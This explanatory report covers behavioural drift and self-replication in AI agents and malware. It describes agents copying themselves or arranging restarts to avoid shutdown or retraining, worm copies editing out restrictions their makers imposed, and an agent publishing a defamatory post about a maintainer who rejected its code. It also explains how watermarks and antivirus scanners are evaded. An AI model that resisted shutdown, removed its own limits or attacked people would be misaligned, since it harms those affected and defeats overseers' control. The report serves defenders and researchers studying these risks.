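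The method can fail when an agent in the middle of the chain revises the code before passing it on. In a smaller test with other kinds of fault, it got 9 of 11 queries right. Both errors occurred because a revision made the copied code behave like an unrelated agent's code that had the same fault earlier.

Missing records cause a worse failure. When Yu and Cui deleted the true source's archive, the method identified another agent as the source in 128 of 135 queries and reported no outside source in the other seven. An investigator would have had no sign that the evidence was incomplete. Operators should therefore keep the archives of retired agents. They can also avoid most of this tracing work by recording every transfer of code when it happens, including the source and receiving versions.

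### Marks that identify a copy

Records of transfers do not help when somebody takes a copy without permission. The owner may then rely on a provenance mark, a hidden pattern that identifies where software came from. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such marks last when someone copies an agent's harness and runs it through a self-improvement program. The program uses a language model to rewrite the prompt and tools and keeps the versions that score well, without looking for the mark.

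Existing marks did badly under GEPA, one of three such programs in the study. A watermark called KGW, which hides a pattern in the choice of words, survived in none of 12 copies because GEPA rewrote the whole prompt. But it lasted through 21 of 24 rounds under a program that edited the prompt piece by piece. The released version of AgentMark, which marks an agent's behaviour, survived in 5 of 12 copies. It survived in 9 of 12 when the researchers moved its code into the main tool file.

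The researchers then designed a mark for agents that search for objects in a simulated household. The harness contains a table of likely locations for each object. Where several locations are almost equally likely, a secret key decides their order. An apple, for example, might be on a side table, in the fridge or on a dining table. Somebody who can only give the agent tasks and watch it search can check for the mark by comparing the search order with the key. Deleting the table of locations lowers the agent's success rate by about 4.6 percentage points, so selection should tend to favour keeping it.

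Li and colleagues detected the key in 62 of 76 copies whose tool file the program had rewritten. The result depended heavily on which model did the rewriting:

| Self-improvement program | Model that rewrote the code | Copies in which the key survived |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Qwen3.6 | 34 of 35 |
| GEPA | Llama 3.3 70B | 7 of 7 |
| GEPA | gpt-6-luna | 6 of 8 |
| GEPA | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 6 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Qwen3.6 | 15 of 20 |

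gpt-oss usually replaced most of the table with a comment that the rest was unchanged, and GEPA saved that shortened file as the new version. The key was also missing from 75–100% of rewrites when the researchers asked Qwen3.6 or gpt-6-luna for more general code. Someone who knows the scheme can shuffle the near-ties without measurably reducing performance. In a second setting, telecom support, every accepted rewrite of the tool file changed the mark, and the researchers detected the mark only in the one copy whose tool file GEPA had not changed.

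False positives were rare. Programs that had never carried the mark triggered detection in 1 of 1,400 tests, and other owners' keys did so in 5 of 1,243. A detected mark is therefore useful evidence that a program is a descendant, though it does not identify which version somebody copied. A missing mark is weak evidence that a program is unrelated, so an operator recalling a faulty version cannot count on marks to find every copy.

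### Why a rollback may be incomplete

Staff who find the cause will want to restore an earlier version, but restoring one part can leave the effects of the change in another. Tallam measures this with a hysteresis ratio:

$$H = \frac{\text{drift remaining after the reversal}}{\text{drift before the reversal}}$$

A ratio of 0 means that the reversal restored the original behaviour, and 1 means that it achieved nothing.

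The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reports a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini. Tallam began with an agent whose instructions told it to be careful and open about uncertainty. New instructions told it to be decisive and leave out most caveats, and a series of users then told it that they valued speed, which it could store in memory. Finally, Tallam restored the careful instructions but left the memory in place. A second model rated how decisive the answers were on five workplace problems, such as whether to pay a suspicious invoice. The average rating was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the changes and 5.4 after the reversal, so

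$$H = \frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0} = 0.68$$

About two-thirds of the change remained. But the experiment had only five tasks and one model, and no condition tested whether the stored requests for speed could have made the careful agent decisive even if nobody had edited its instructions.

The revised paper adds a pilot with two small models, ten tasks and 240 responses. The pilot compares the texts directly instead of asking a model to rate them. The ratio was 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5 when measured by similarity in meaning, and 0.92 and 0.95 when measured by the number of characters that differed. Tallam gives the second measure less weight because it is sensitive to length, and the answers had become much shorter.

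The higher ratios are not stronger evidence of lasting drift. The pilot's memory was a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers, written in advance. It was the same whatever the agent's instructions, so it could not have preserved any influence from the edited instructions. Adding it may just have changed the agent's answers. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate a lasting effect from the ordinary effect of different context, and plans a larger study that also clears the memory.

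Both experiments still support the modest conclusion that restoring an agent's instructions does not undo the effects of its memory. If the shop restored only the refund agent's workflow, the policy check would run again, but the agent would keep its note about late parcels and the tool that pays for single items. The next edit that skipped the check to save time would bring back the $120 refunds.

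### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act through a user's computer and online accounts.

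Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh published extracts from the operator's account in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words.

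The agent's character came from a text file called SOUL.md, which contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down". The file ended with an invitation for the agent to rewrite it: "This file is yours to evolve." Self-editing could therefore have made the agent more combative, and Shambaugh took this possibility seriously, but neither account establishes that it happened.

Some evidence points to a human author. One line reads "Your a scientific programming God!" and another misspells "amendment", errors that would be unusual for a language model. Other lines resemble a model's writing. The operator did not know when two important lines, about not standing down and championing free speech, had been added to the file or changed. The agent had spent time early on using Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have picked up ideas there.

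Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The 75% includes both the case where the operator had made a file combative and the case where the agent had edited the file itself, and he thought the truth lay somewhere between them. In an earlier post on The Shamblog, he showed that the attack came eight hours into 59 hours of almost continuous activity, which makes an autonomous agent more plausible but does not rule out an instruction from the operator.

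A dated history of SOUL.md, kept where the agent could not alter it, would have shown who or what wrote each line and whether the line was there before the attack. The file told the agent to inform its user of any edits, but such an instruction leaves no record if the agent ignores it. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so a useful history would have included which model was behind each action. Without these records, nobody can tell whether this was behavioural drift, a badly chosen starting configuration or a deliberate attack.

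Even a complete history would not prove that particular lines caused the attack. To test that, an investigator would have to recreate the situation many times with and without those lines. Restoring an old SOUL.md also would not have removed the post, which stayed online after the agent published an apology.

### A rollback procedure

The shop should rehearse a rollback on a test system before it needs one. After a real alarm, staff can take these steps:

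1. **Stop the harm without destroying the evidence.** Suspend the agent's payments and its permission to modify itself, and pass refund requests to staff. Save the current model, memory, tools, workflow, settings and logs before changing anything.

2. **Find where the behaviour began.** Run the failing conversation on saved versions, then remove changes one at a time to find every ingredient. If any records are missing, write down what they would have shown instead of assuming that the nearest match is the source.

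3. **List everything the affected versions produced.** Include memory notes, tools, scheduled tasks, training data and code that other agents have adopted.

4. **Restore all the parts from the same date.** Replace the code, instructions, workflow, tools, retrieval settings, permissions and, if they changed, the weights. If the vendor has withdrawn the old model, treat the result as a new version and test it as one.

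5. **Restore the memory separately from the facts the shop still needs.** Go back to a dated copy from before the first harmful note. Staff can then add back later information that they have checked, such as a customer's new address, but not the agent's lessons about what earns high ratings.

6. **Deal with the copies.** Stop every running instance, including test servers and standby machines, and mark affected backups so that nobody restores them by mistake. Cancel the old versions' access keys and have the payment service reject their hashes. Warn anyone outside the shop who received the code.

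7. **Repair what happened outside the agent.** Correct orders and payments, and contact affected customers. Some effects will remain, because customers who received unexpected refunds may ask for them again.

8. **Measure whether the rollback worked.** Run the audited, faulty and restored versions on the same conversations, and run the audited version twice, as in the adoption procedure. If unrequested refunds went from 0% to 2% and the rollback reduced them to 0.5%, the hysteresis ratio is 0.25, and staff should look for a part they missed.

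9. **Remove the reason for the change.** Exclude the ratings that the faulty versions earned through refunds, and correct the fitness measure. Otherwise the restored agent may learn the same behaviour again.

10. **Restart in stages.** Begin with a small share of conversations and have staff approve every payment. Allow new modifications only after the restored version has passed its tests and the action rates have returned to their audited levels.

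## Recognising malicious programs that copy and alter themselves

The shop can recall a faulty refund agent because it knows where every copy runs. Nobody has that information for malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another. A replicator is a program that makes working copies of itself, with or without changes. Malicious replicators are selected by survival rather than by a score. Their history shows how far descendants change under those conditions and how defenders recognise them afterwards.

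### Viruses and worms

A virus inserts itself into other programs or files and spreads when people run or share them. A worm sends itself across a network to new machines without waiting for a user. A trojan does not copy itself and relies on users to spread it. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, reports that trojans made up 87% of the malware detected by the security company Symantec in 2013, viruses 9% and worms 4%.

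In November 1983 Fred Cohen ran some of the first experiments with a computer virus. He put the virus in a useful program on a shared university computer and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. The virus did no damage and reported what it infected. In each of five trials it gave Cohen full control of the system in under an hour, and once in under five minutes. Soon after these experiments, he proved that no program can detect every virus. His definition of a virus covered programs that change, because it required only "a possibly evolved copy" of the original.

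Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the Morris worm on 2 November 1988. The worm did not change as it spread, but Morris still misjudged what it would do. Before settling on a machine, it checked whether a copy was already running there. Administrators could have stopped it by faking a running copy, so Morris made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine.

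If copies of the Morris worm reached one machine 70 times, about ten would stay despite the worm's check for existing copies. The accumulated copies slowed computers across the early Internet until many were unusable. The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines is a rough guess. The harm came from the number of copies and how often they reached the same machine. Each copy followed Morris's instructions, so a test of one copy on one machine would have shown nothing wrong.

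### What changes from copy to copy

Early antivirus programs searched files for signatures, which are sequences of bytes that appear in every known copy of a malicious program and rarely anywhere else. Virus writers responded by making the copies differ from one another.

| Type | What differs between copies | What stays the same | What a scanner can look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | The main code, which each copy scrambles with a new key | The short routine that unscrambles it | That routine |
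| Polymorphic | The scrambled code and the unscrambling routine | The main code, once unscrambled | The main code, after the program has unscrambled itself on a simulated computer |
| Metamorphic | All the code, which the program rewrites in equivalent forms | What the code does | Its actions |

A program can double a number by adding it to itself or by multiplying it by two. The result is the same, but the bytes differ. With 20 independent choices of this kind, a program has more than a million forms that all do the same thing. A signature taken from one of them may match few of the others.

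Behavioural detection looks at a program's actions rather than its bytes, such as altering other programs or arranging to start whenever the computer does. In *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2011, first presented in 2008), Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami point out that a behavioural signature works equally well against every cosmetic variant. Attackers created more than 700,000 malicious programs in 2007, and the paper credits the combination of behavioural and byte-based detection with helping antivirus systems cope. According to Smith, Symantec acknowledged that generic rules were one reason it recorded fewer new Windows variants from 2006.

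Behavioural detection can mistake legitimate software for malware, because installers and updaters also alter programs and set themselves to start automatically. Customers object when a scanner blocks legitimate software, so vendors allow some suspicious behaviour. Simulated computers can also run each program for only a limited time.

An auditor of the refund agent needs behavioural tests as well as hashes, because the agent's behaviour can change while the agent looks almost the same. One edited condition in the workflow was enough to let unrequested refunds through. Virus scanners have the opposite problem of recognising the same behaviour in code that looks new.

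### Whether changing appearance counts as evolution

Iliopoulos and colleagues argue that ordinary malware does not undergo Darwinian evolution. Malware replicates, but its copies vary only in appearance. If every copy does the same things, they argue, no copy reproduces better than another, so selection has nothing to act on. A defence that recognises the shared behaviour can also wipe out every copy.

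The argument is too strong as stated. Where scanners rely on signatures, a cosmetic change can help a copy survive while its relatives are deleted. The paper itself describes a variant of the CIH virus that arose when a random fault altered a nonessential part of the code. The variant could still copy itself, but most scanners missed it.

A better reason why polymorphic malware rarely evolves is that its copies do not inherit the appearance that helped their parent evade detection. The program scrambles its code each time it copies itself, so the offspring of a copy that evades the scanner may still be caught. In the Price equation, the transmission term can cancel a positive selection term. Smith similarly compares these changes to silent mutations in genetics. The engine that produces them may help a virus, but a particular mutation gives it no further advantage.

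Iliopoulos and colleagues thought malware would evolve if its copies differed in function. Random changes to ordinary machine code almost always break it, so they imagined a program that occasionally added working functions from other software on the same machine to its own code. Most additions would make no difference, but a few might help a copy pass for a legitimate program, and scanners would miss those copies. Behavioural detection would then select for the descendants that it was least able to recognise.

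How fast this could happen is much less certain. The paper cites an experiment in which bacteria acquired a new way of feeding after about 31,500 generations, and suggests that computer viruses could go through that many within weeks. A virus would need a new generation every minute to do so in three weeks, while defenders were trying to remove it. Only one of the experiment's twelve bacterial populations had acquired the ability by then, so going through that many generations does not guarantee a new ability.

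The paper states that no known malware was designed to change its function between generations, and it acknowledges that evolution might mostly produce harmless forms. Evolving programs might also share features that defenders could learn to detect.

### Variants that nobody wrote

Macro viruses are the clearest case of malicious programs in the wild producing variants that nobody planned. A macro is a short program stored in a document to automate a routine task. From 1996, virus writers used macros in Microsoft Office to infect one document after another. Iliopoulos and colleagues report that an error in Microsoft Word randomly corrupted these viruses when Word copied them, creating thousands of variants.

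Many damaged copies of Word viruses still worked because the original virus writers had included an instruction to continue after an error. Word skipped the lines it could not process, so a copy could spread as long as the command that copied it was intact. Suppose a virus has 100 lines, of which five are essential for copying. A fault in one random line leaves 95% of copies able to spread. After ten such faults in a lineage, about 60% of descendants can still spread.

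Unplanned variants also arose when two viruses infected the same document and their macros merged. In other cases, a virus called Pinfi infected worms and spread with them, and security products did not always recognise the combination.

Smith contradicts this account, stating that people designed every new variant found up to 2014. But he says so in passing, while explaining how he counted variants, and does not discuss the Word error. His data also covered only threats that Symantec thought important enough to name. Péter Ször analysed viruses at Symantec, so the specific cases in his paper are better evidence, although the paper gives no source for the figure of "thousands".

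These variants show that copying faults can produce working descendants, but not that the descendants gained new abilities. Most had probably just lost something they did not need. According to Smith, macro viruses had almost disappeared by 2006, after scanners improved and Microsoft made Office prompt users before running macros.

The same tolerance of errors can cause drift in an agent. If the refund agent's workflow continues whenever a step fails, refunds will go through unchecked when the policy check is damaged. Later versions will inherit the damage, and conversations will seem to run normally. The shop should make payments fail when the check fails.

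### Sperl's mutating Windows programs

In *Taking the redpill* (2010), Thomas Sperl tested some of these ideas on ordinary Windows computers. His program copied itself within one folder and randomly altered its copies. It used an intermediate language designed to tolerate such changes better than machine code. Separate guard programs closed copies that had crashed or become stuck.

After some hundred generations of the first long run, every program was identical. A mutation had disabled the step that altered the copies in one lineage, which took over because its offspring were always intact. Between 68% and 90% of the other programs' offspring carried at least one alteration, and many of those did not work. Sperl wanted evolution to continue, so he added a guard that deleted identical programs.

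In the next run, which lasted an estimated 400 to 600 generations, the descendants differed from the original by 192 mutations on average. Many of these mutations were in unused parts of the file. One of the few that Sperl examined let a program use three more characters when naming its copies, which changed its behaviour without helping or harming it.

Sperl estimated that the intermediate language tolerated 42% of mutations, compared with about 12% for machine code. His counts give about 62% for the intermediate language; he calculated the 42% using a figure that does not match the one in his results. With either percentage, the intermediate language appears to tolerate a larger share of mutations than machine code. But the machine-code estimate is based on only ten surviving mutations, and each estimate comes from a single population whose members share much of their ancestry.

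In a later experiment, reported in *Imitation of Life* (Sperl, 2011), some programs largely escaped the guard against clones after about seven and a half hours. Sperl took this as a sign that such programs can get past controls very quickly, but he did not analyse the mutated code, so the cause is unknown. Similarly, Avida programs evolved to pass Charles Ofria's test, but Ofria found out how they did it.

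Sperl also gave programs a long stretch of unused random code, and mutations switched on parts of it. One program ran 33 of these random instructions without harm, and another called a Windows function without crashing. These results support Iliopoulos and colleagues' claim that programs can survive changes in function, but not their prediction that useful new functions will accumulate, because the changes brought no advantage. Sperl noted that selection was nearly absent from his first experiments, whereas real malware constantly faces antivirus software.

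### The reproduction number

Whether a replicator spreads depends on its reproduction number, $R$, the average number of new infections that each copy causes before somebody removes it. In the simplest case,

$$R = c \times p$$

where $c$ is the number of vulnerable machines that a copy can reach and $p$ is its chance of infecting each one. Above 1, the number of infections tends to grow with each round of copying. Below 1, it shrinks.

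Suppose each copy of a worm in a company's network can reach 20 vulnerable machines and infects 10% of them, so $R$, the average number of machines each copy infects, is 2. Staff notice the worm when it is on 100 machines. They divide the network into segments and control the connections between them, so each copy can reach only eight vulnerable machines. This lowers $R$ to $8 \times 0.1 = 0.8$.

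| Round of copying | New infections if $R$ stays at 2 | New infections if $R$ falls to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 80 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 33 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 11 |

In practice, growth in the first column would slow as the worm ran out of uninfected machines. The second column shows that even a shrinking outbreak continues for a while. The 100 infections lead to another $100 \times 0.8/(1-0.8) = 400$ on average. Staff still have to clean the infected machines, but they can now keep up with new infections.

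Patching also lowers $R$. If staff repaired the vulnerability on 60% of machines before the worm reached them, each copy would find eight vulnerable machines instead of 20, and by the same formula $R$ would again be 0.8.

A scanner that blocked 60% of infections would also bring $R$ down to 0.8, by lowering $p$ to 0.04. But that reduction lasts only while the scanner recognises the copies. Suppose one copy in 1,000 changes in a way the scanner misses, and its offspring inherit the change. The chance that this happens at least once among the next 400 copies is $1-0.999^{400}$, or about 33%. The new variant's reproduction number would be 2. Changing its appearance does not help a worm cross a closed connection, so segmentation is the more dependable control.

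An average can hide a highly connected machine. If an administrator's laptop can still connect to every network segment, a worm that infects it can start an outbreak in all of them. Smith notes that a few computers on the Internet have far more connections than the rest, and that in theory this leaves almost no threshold below which a worm must die out. The formula also assumes that a worm's chance of success is fixed, but this may not hold for a worm that can reason about its targets.

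### PROMPTFLUX

In June 2025 Google's threat analysts found a program that used a language model to disguise itself. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, named it PROMPTFLUX. The program requested code from Google's Gemini model to help it avoid antivirus software, and it tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders.

One version of PROMPTFLUX was designed to have Gemini rewrite its entire source code every hour. The instructions required each new version to keep the same payload, Gemini key and ability to rewrite itself. PROMPTFLUX was therefore an attempt at a metamorphic program, with a language model in place of the usual rewriting engine. In Iliopoulos and colleagues' terms, its author wanted variation in appearance and tried to prevent variation in function.

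A language model may not follow such instructions exactly. A rewrite could drop a feature or add a fault, and any copy that still ran would pass the change on, much as the damaged macro viruses did. PROMPTFLUX also requested the newest release of the model, so an update by Google could have altered its rewrites without its author doing anything. These are possibilities, and Google does not report any lineage of rewritten copies in use.

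PROMPTFLUX was also unfinished. In one version, the author had switched off the function that updated the program. Google judged that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device or network, and disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google found the malware among files uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. Its author kept submitting new versions there, probably to see whether scanners caught them, so a person was still selecting the versions.

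Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, considered the threat exaggerated. According to Dir.bg's *Google откри три вируса, които използват изкуствен интелект, за да засилят атаките*, he thought the requests to Gemini were too vague to produce anything dangerous. Google described the same kind of request as highly specific. It was specific about the format of the answer but general about the code, leaving the model to work out how to evade antivirus software. A stronger model might do more of that work, so Hutchins's criticism applies better to the 2025 samples than to the technique.

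A program that uses an outside model to rewrite itself must contain its instructions for the model and a key for the service, so defenders can search for both even if the code changes every hour. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, from the security company SentinelOne, describes such a search across a year of VirusTotal files. The company's researchers found more than 7,000 files containing keys, used a language model to help judge which had malicious instructions, and discovered previously unknown malware. The provider can also cancel a key, which stops every copy that depends on it from rewriting itself. A program that ran its own model would not have this weakness.

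### How far such malware has spread

Threat reports from 2026 describe attackers using AI more, but little malware that rewrites itself. In February, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described HONESTCUE, which uses Gemini to generate code that downloads and runs a second malicious program, but not to update itself. Google had seen no fundamental change in the threat from experimental malware of this kind.

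The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) lists four malware families that use language models for disguise, and places only PROMPTFLUX in the category for programs that modify their own code while running. Another program, PROMPTSPY, runs on Android and uses Gemini to decide where to tap on the screen. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said in May that comparable malware was in circulation but "mostly experimental", according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026).

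Data from customers' computers also suggest that such programs are rare. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined more than 400 malware samples with some connection to AI, including programs that merely imitated an AI brand. Its report, *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), states that only 12 of them, or 3%, had appeared on machines protected by the company's software. Seven of the 12 were variants of FunkSec, ransomware that people had probably written with a model's help. PROMPTFLUX was not among the five families found on those machines. The count covers one company's customers and cannot include malware that nobody detected, so it does not show that such programs are absent.

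By November attackers had made a serious advance in automation. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a group of agents that compared web applications before and after security updates, worked out what the updates had fixed, and wrote and launched attacks without a person in the loop. But the agents ran on the attacker's own server, and the article does not describe them spreading copies of themselves to victims.

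### Telling an approved agent from a replicator

A company's coding agent might rewrite software, save new versions and send requests to a language model. The malware PROMPTFLUX was built to do the same, so a rule based only on these behaviours would flag both. Staff can tell them apart by checking what the company has authorised.

| What staff observe | What they would expect from the shop's agents | What they should investigate |
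|---|---|---|
| A new version | A matching proposal, test results and approval | A version that is running without these records |
| A copy of the program | A copy in the sandbox, the archive or the deployment system | A copy on a shared drive or an employee's laptop |
| An automatic start | A start by the deployment system | A program that has added itself to a computer's start-up list |
| Requests to a model | Requests through the shop's own account | An unknown key, or a program that has no need for a model |
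| A rewrite | A change linked to a failure in the logs | A change that only makes the code harder to recognise |

The shop can go further and allow only approved versions to run. An allowlist contains the hashes of permitted programs, and every other program is blocked, so a malicious program cannot get through by changing its appearance. The agent's own new versions are also blocked until their hashes are added. The deployment system should add a hash only after the version has passed the adoption procedure, and neither agent should be able to edit the list.

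Iliopoulos and colleagues warn that allowlists usually cover executable files and can miss scripts, documents and attacks that exist only in a computer's memory. An agent's behaviour also depends on files that are not executable. Help Net Security reports that suspected North Korean attackers altered settings files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that starting the agent would download a backdoor. An allowlist that covered only the agent's program would not have detected the change. The shop's list should therefore include prompts, settings and workflow files. The refund agent's memory changes too often for the list, which is another reason to keep the refund limit in the payment service.

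## Judging the risk from replicators run by language models

PROMPTFLUX depended on Google's model for new code. In 2026 two research groups built replicators that carry a freely downloadable model, and let these programs spread on test machines. The danger from such programs depends on how they would fare against real defences, whether AI systems copy themselves when nobody tells them to, and whether the copies evolve.

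### The Toronto worm

Traditional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they use stops them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out how to attack each machine it reaches. The worm runs on an open-weights model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU). Copies on machines with a suitable GPU run the model there, and copies on weaker machines send their queries to those machines. The attacker pays nothing for the computing, and no AI company can switch the worm off. According to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026), the researchers withheld the model's name and the details of the agent's design.

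The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small devices. They ran it 15 times for seven days each, with nobody directing it. On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses per run, took full control of 23.1 machines and installed a running copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copying reached seven generations, and the average run reached about five.

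The worm exploited 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70%. The paper also states that it exploited 73.8% of the network, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats this figure, but 73.8% is 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 weaknesses identified.

About 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and most failures came from errors in the code that the model wrote. The worm retried after failures, often from a different copy. If every attempt had a 44% chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed 82% of the time, but the machines differed widely. Every attempt on one machine succeeded, while attempts on two others each succeeded only once in about 50 tries. Once the worm controlled a machine, it installed a working copy 88% of the time, using tools that the researchers had written to do this.

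Conditions were nearly ideal for a worm. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach every other machine, and none ran software to detect or block attacks. In the main runs, the researchers also ran the model on a shared pool of GPUs, so the worm didn't have to supply its own computing power. Even with this help, it took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. In a separate test, copies of the worm set up the model on a captured machine and started work in 22 of 32 attempts. The experiment shows that a small model can drive a worm, but not how far the worm would get in a defended company.

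### Drift from the attacker's own design

Several times, copies of the worm edited their own source code unprompted, and some of these edits removed a restriction the researchers had built in.

This is behavioural drift even from the attacker's design. The researchers, standing in for the attacker, launched a program with the restriction, and some of the running versions no longer had it, though nobody had authorised the change. A criminal might also want limits, for example to spare certain computers or to keep a worm inside one company, and testing the original program would not show whether its descendants would keep them. Morris misjudged how often identical copies of his worm would return to the same machine. Anyone launching a worm like the Toronto one would also have to predict how the copies would change.

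Defenders have a similar problem. Marcus Hutchins stopped WannaCry by triggering a check in its code. If analysts found such a check in one captured copy of a self-editing worm, they could not assume the other copies still had it.

The worm's edits did not let it out of the laboratory, because the containment controls ran outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not change them. Guan and colleagues also inspected each machine directly instead of relying on the worm's logs, since a copy that can edit its own code can falsify what it reports.

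### Copying on instruction and copying unprompted

The Toronto worm copied itself because its makers built it to. The best-known experiments mostly do not test whether AI systems would copy themselves without being asked.

Those experiments come from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told two agents to replicate themselves on the computer they were running on. To count as a success, an attempt had to produce a separate, working copy of both the model and the program around it. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the same group tested 32 systems. This time each agent had to copy itself into a new container, a sealed-off environment that behaves like a separate computer. The researchers supplied the login details.

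In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation Palisade also required agents to break into a vulnerable server before copying themselves to it.

| Study | What the researchers told the agent to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Replicate itself on the same computer | 5 of 10 trials with Llama 3.1 70B, 9 of 10 with Qwen2.5 72B |
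| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Replicate itself and tell the copy to do the same | Some successes with both models |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Replicate itself in a new container | 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Analyse an upgrade notice and try to keep the system running | A reported case of copying, with one model |
| Air and colleagues | Break into a server and install a copy of itself there | 16 of 48 runs with Qwen3.6-27B, leaving out refusals |

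"No human intervention" in the 2025 title means that people assigned the task but did not help once it had begun. The upgrade case is the only one in the table without an instruction to copy. The researchers asked the agent to analyse a notice that the old system would shut down permanently because of its risk of self-replication, and to try to maintain the system's "persistent operation" during the upgrade. The agent then copied itself to another server without being told to, but the request had given it a reason to stay running, and the notice had already mentioned replication.

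In two other Fudan results that sound spontaneous, the agents were following instructions. In 2024, an agent copied itself before a shutdown because someone had added code with instructions to do so. In 2025, an agent arranged to restart after being stopped, after the researchers had asked it to prevent its process from being killed.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested more than 20 agents under conditions closer to ordinary work, using realistic tasks in simulated production systems. Air and colleagues report that more than half of the models tried to copy themselves under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster, a group of computers managed together. Starting extra copies of a program is also a normal way to handle heavy traffic on a cluster, so an agent that tries to copy itself is not necessarily trying to escape. The concern is an agent that makes more copies than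 its task requires or its operator allows.

Air and colleagues also cite experiments in which models tried to copy their weights elsewhere after receiving information that developers would replace or retrain them. But they report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though measured replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The evidence that AI systems can copy themselves is much stronger than the evidence that they do so unprompted. Unprompted attempts have mostly appeared in situations designed to provoke them.

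### No confirmed case outside a laboratory

As of early December 2026, no published report confirms that a replicator run by a language model has spread outside a laboratory. PROMPTFLUX was unfinished, and the attacking agents that Google described in November ran on the attacker's own server. In October, *AI models are approaching the ability to replicate autonomously* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) still described fully independent replication as unproven. That essay is a secondary source, and an unnoticed worm would not appear in any report.

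Such a worm would spread less easily on real networks. In Air and colleagues' experiments, each server had a single, easy weakness and no defences, and the agents had its address. The researchers think the main obstacle for a real replicator would be finding servers that it can reach, break into and use to run a model. Trevor Horwitz, the security chief at TrustNet, told TechTarget that the inconsistent set-ups and security tools of real networks also make spreading harder. He thinks attackers are more likely to start by using AI for separate steps of an attack.

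But models are improving quickly. When Air and colleagues asked Claude models to break into a computer and install a copy of Qwen, the success rate rose from 6% with Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Claude was installing another company's model, so these runs did not test whether it could copy itself. The results still suggest that the lack of cases outside the lab in 2026 is weak evidence about the risk in later years.

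### Whether these replicators evolve

The experiments provide only part of what natural selection requires.

| Ingredient | What the experiments found | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Copies made further copies, for three rounds at Palisade and up to seven generations in Toronto | Continued copying against active defences |
| Variation | Copies differed in their set-up and occasionally in their code | Differences that regularly affect how well a copy spreads |
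| Inherited change | Toronto copies passed on what they had learned about targets, and some new copies started from edited code | Edits that persist through many generations |
| Selection over generations | On some machines, edited copies ran where unedited ones had failed | An edited version displacing others across a population |

Much of the variation could not be inherited. Two identical copies may approach the same machine differently because a language model's answers are partly random, but the next copy is no more likely to repeat a choice that happened to work. The model's weights stayed the same throughout. Selection could more plausibly act on shared passwords and edited code, because copies could inherit them.

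Seven generations give selection little time to change a population. Among the payment agents, the habit of skipping confirmation started at 1% and gave its carriers 1.2 times as many descendants, but after seven generations it would have reached only about 3.5%. Nobody could detect a change that small among 20 machines. At the Toronto worm's average pace of about five generations a week, 1,000 generations would take nearly four years. The Palisade chain was much faster, completing three rounds in 2 hours and 41 minutes. At that rate, 1,000 generations would take about 37 days if the replicator kept finding suitable machines and nobody stopped it.

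Agents that write code may not need so many generations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares them to bacteria, which can acquire a gene for antibiotic resistance from an unrelated species instead of waiting for the right mutation. An agent could likewise find and add code for a function it lacked. But the Toronto edits are better described as repairs than as evolution, because an agent changed the code to remove an obstacle, without a long competition between versions. Behavioural drift can therefore occur in a replicator well before anyone can demonstrate evolution.

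Rana and Singh propose checking for five properties: copying, lasting changes, ways of producing variation, selection pressures, and access to an environment such as a browser or cloud service. The Toronto worm has all of them, with survival as the selection pressure. The refund agent has all of them except copying. The checklist can identify systems that *could* evolve outside human control. Researchers would have to trace a system's lineage to find out whether it has evolved, as they did with programs in Tierra and Avida.

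### The dispute over evolvable AI

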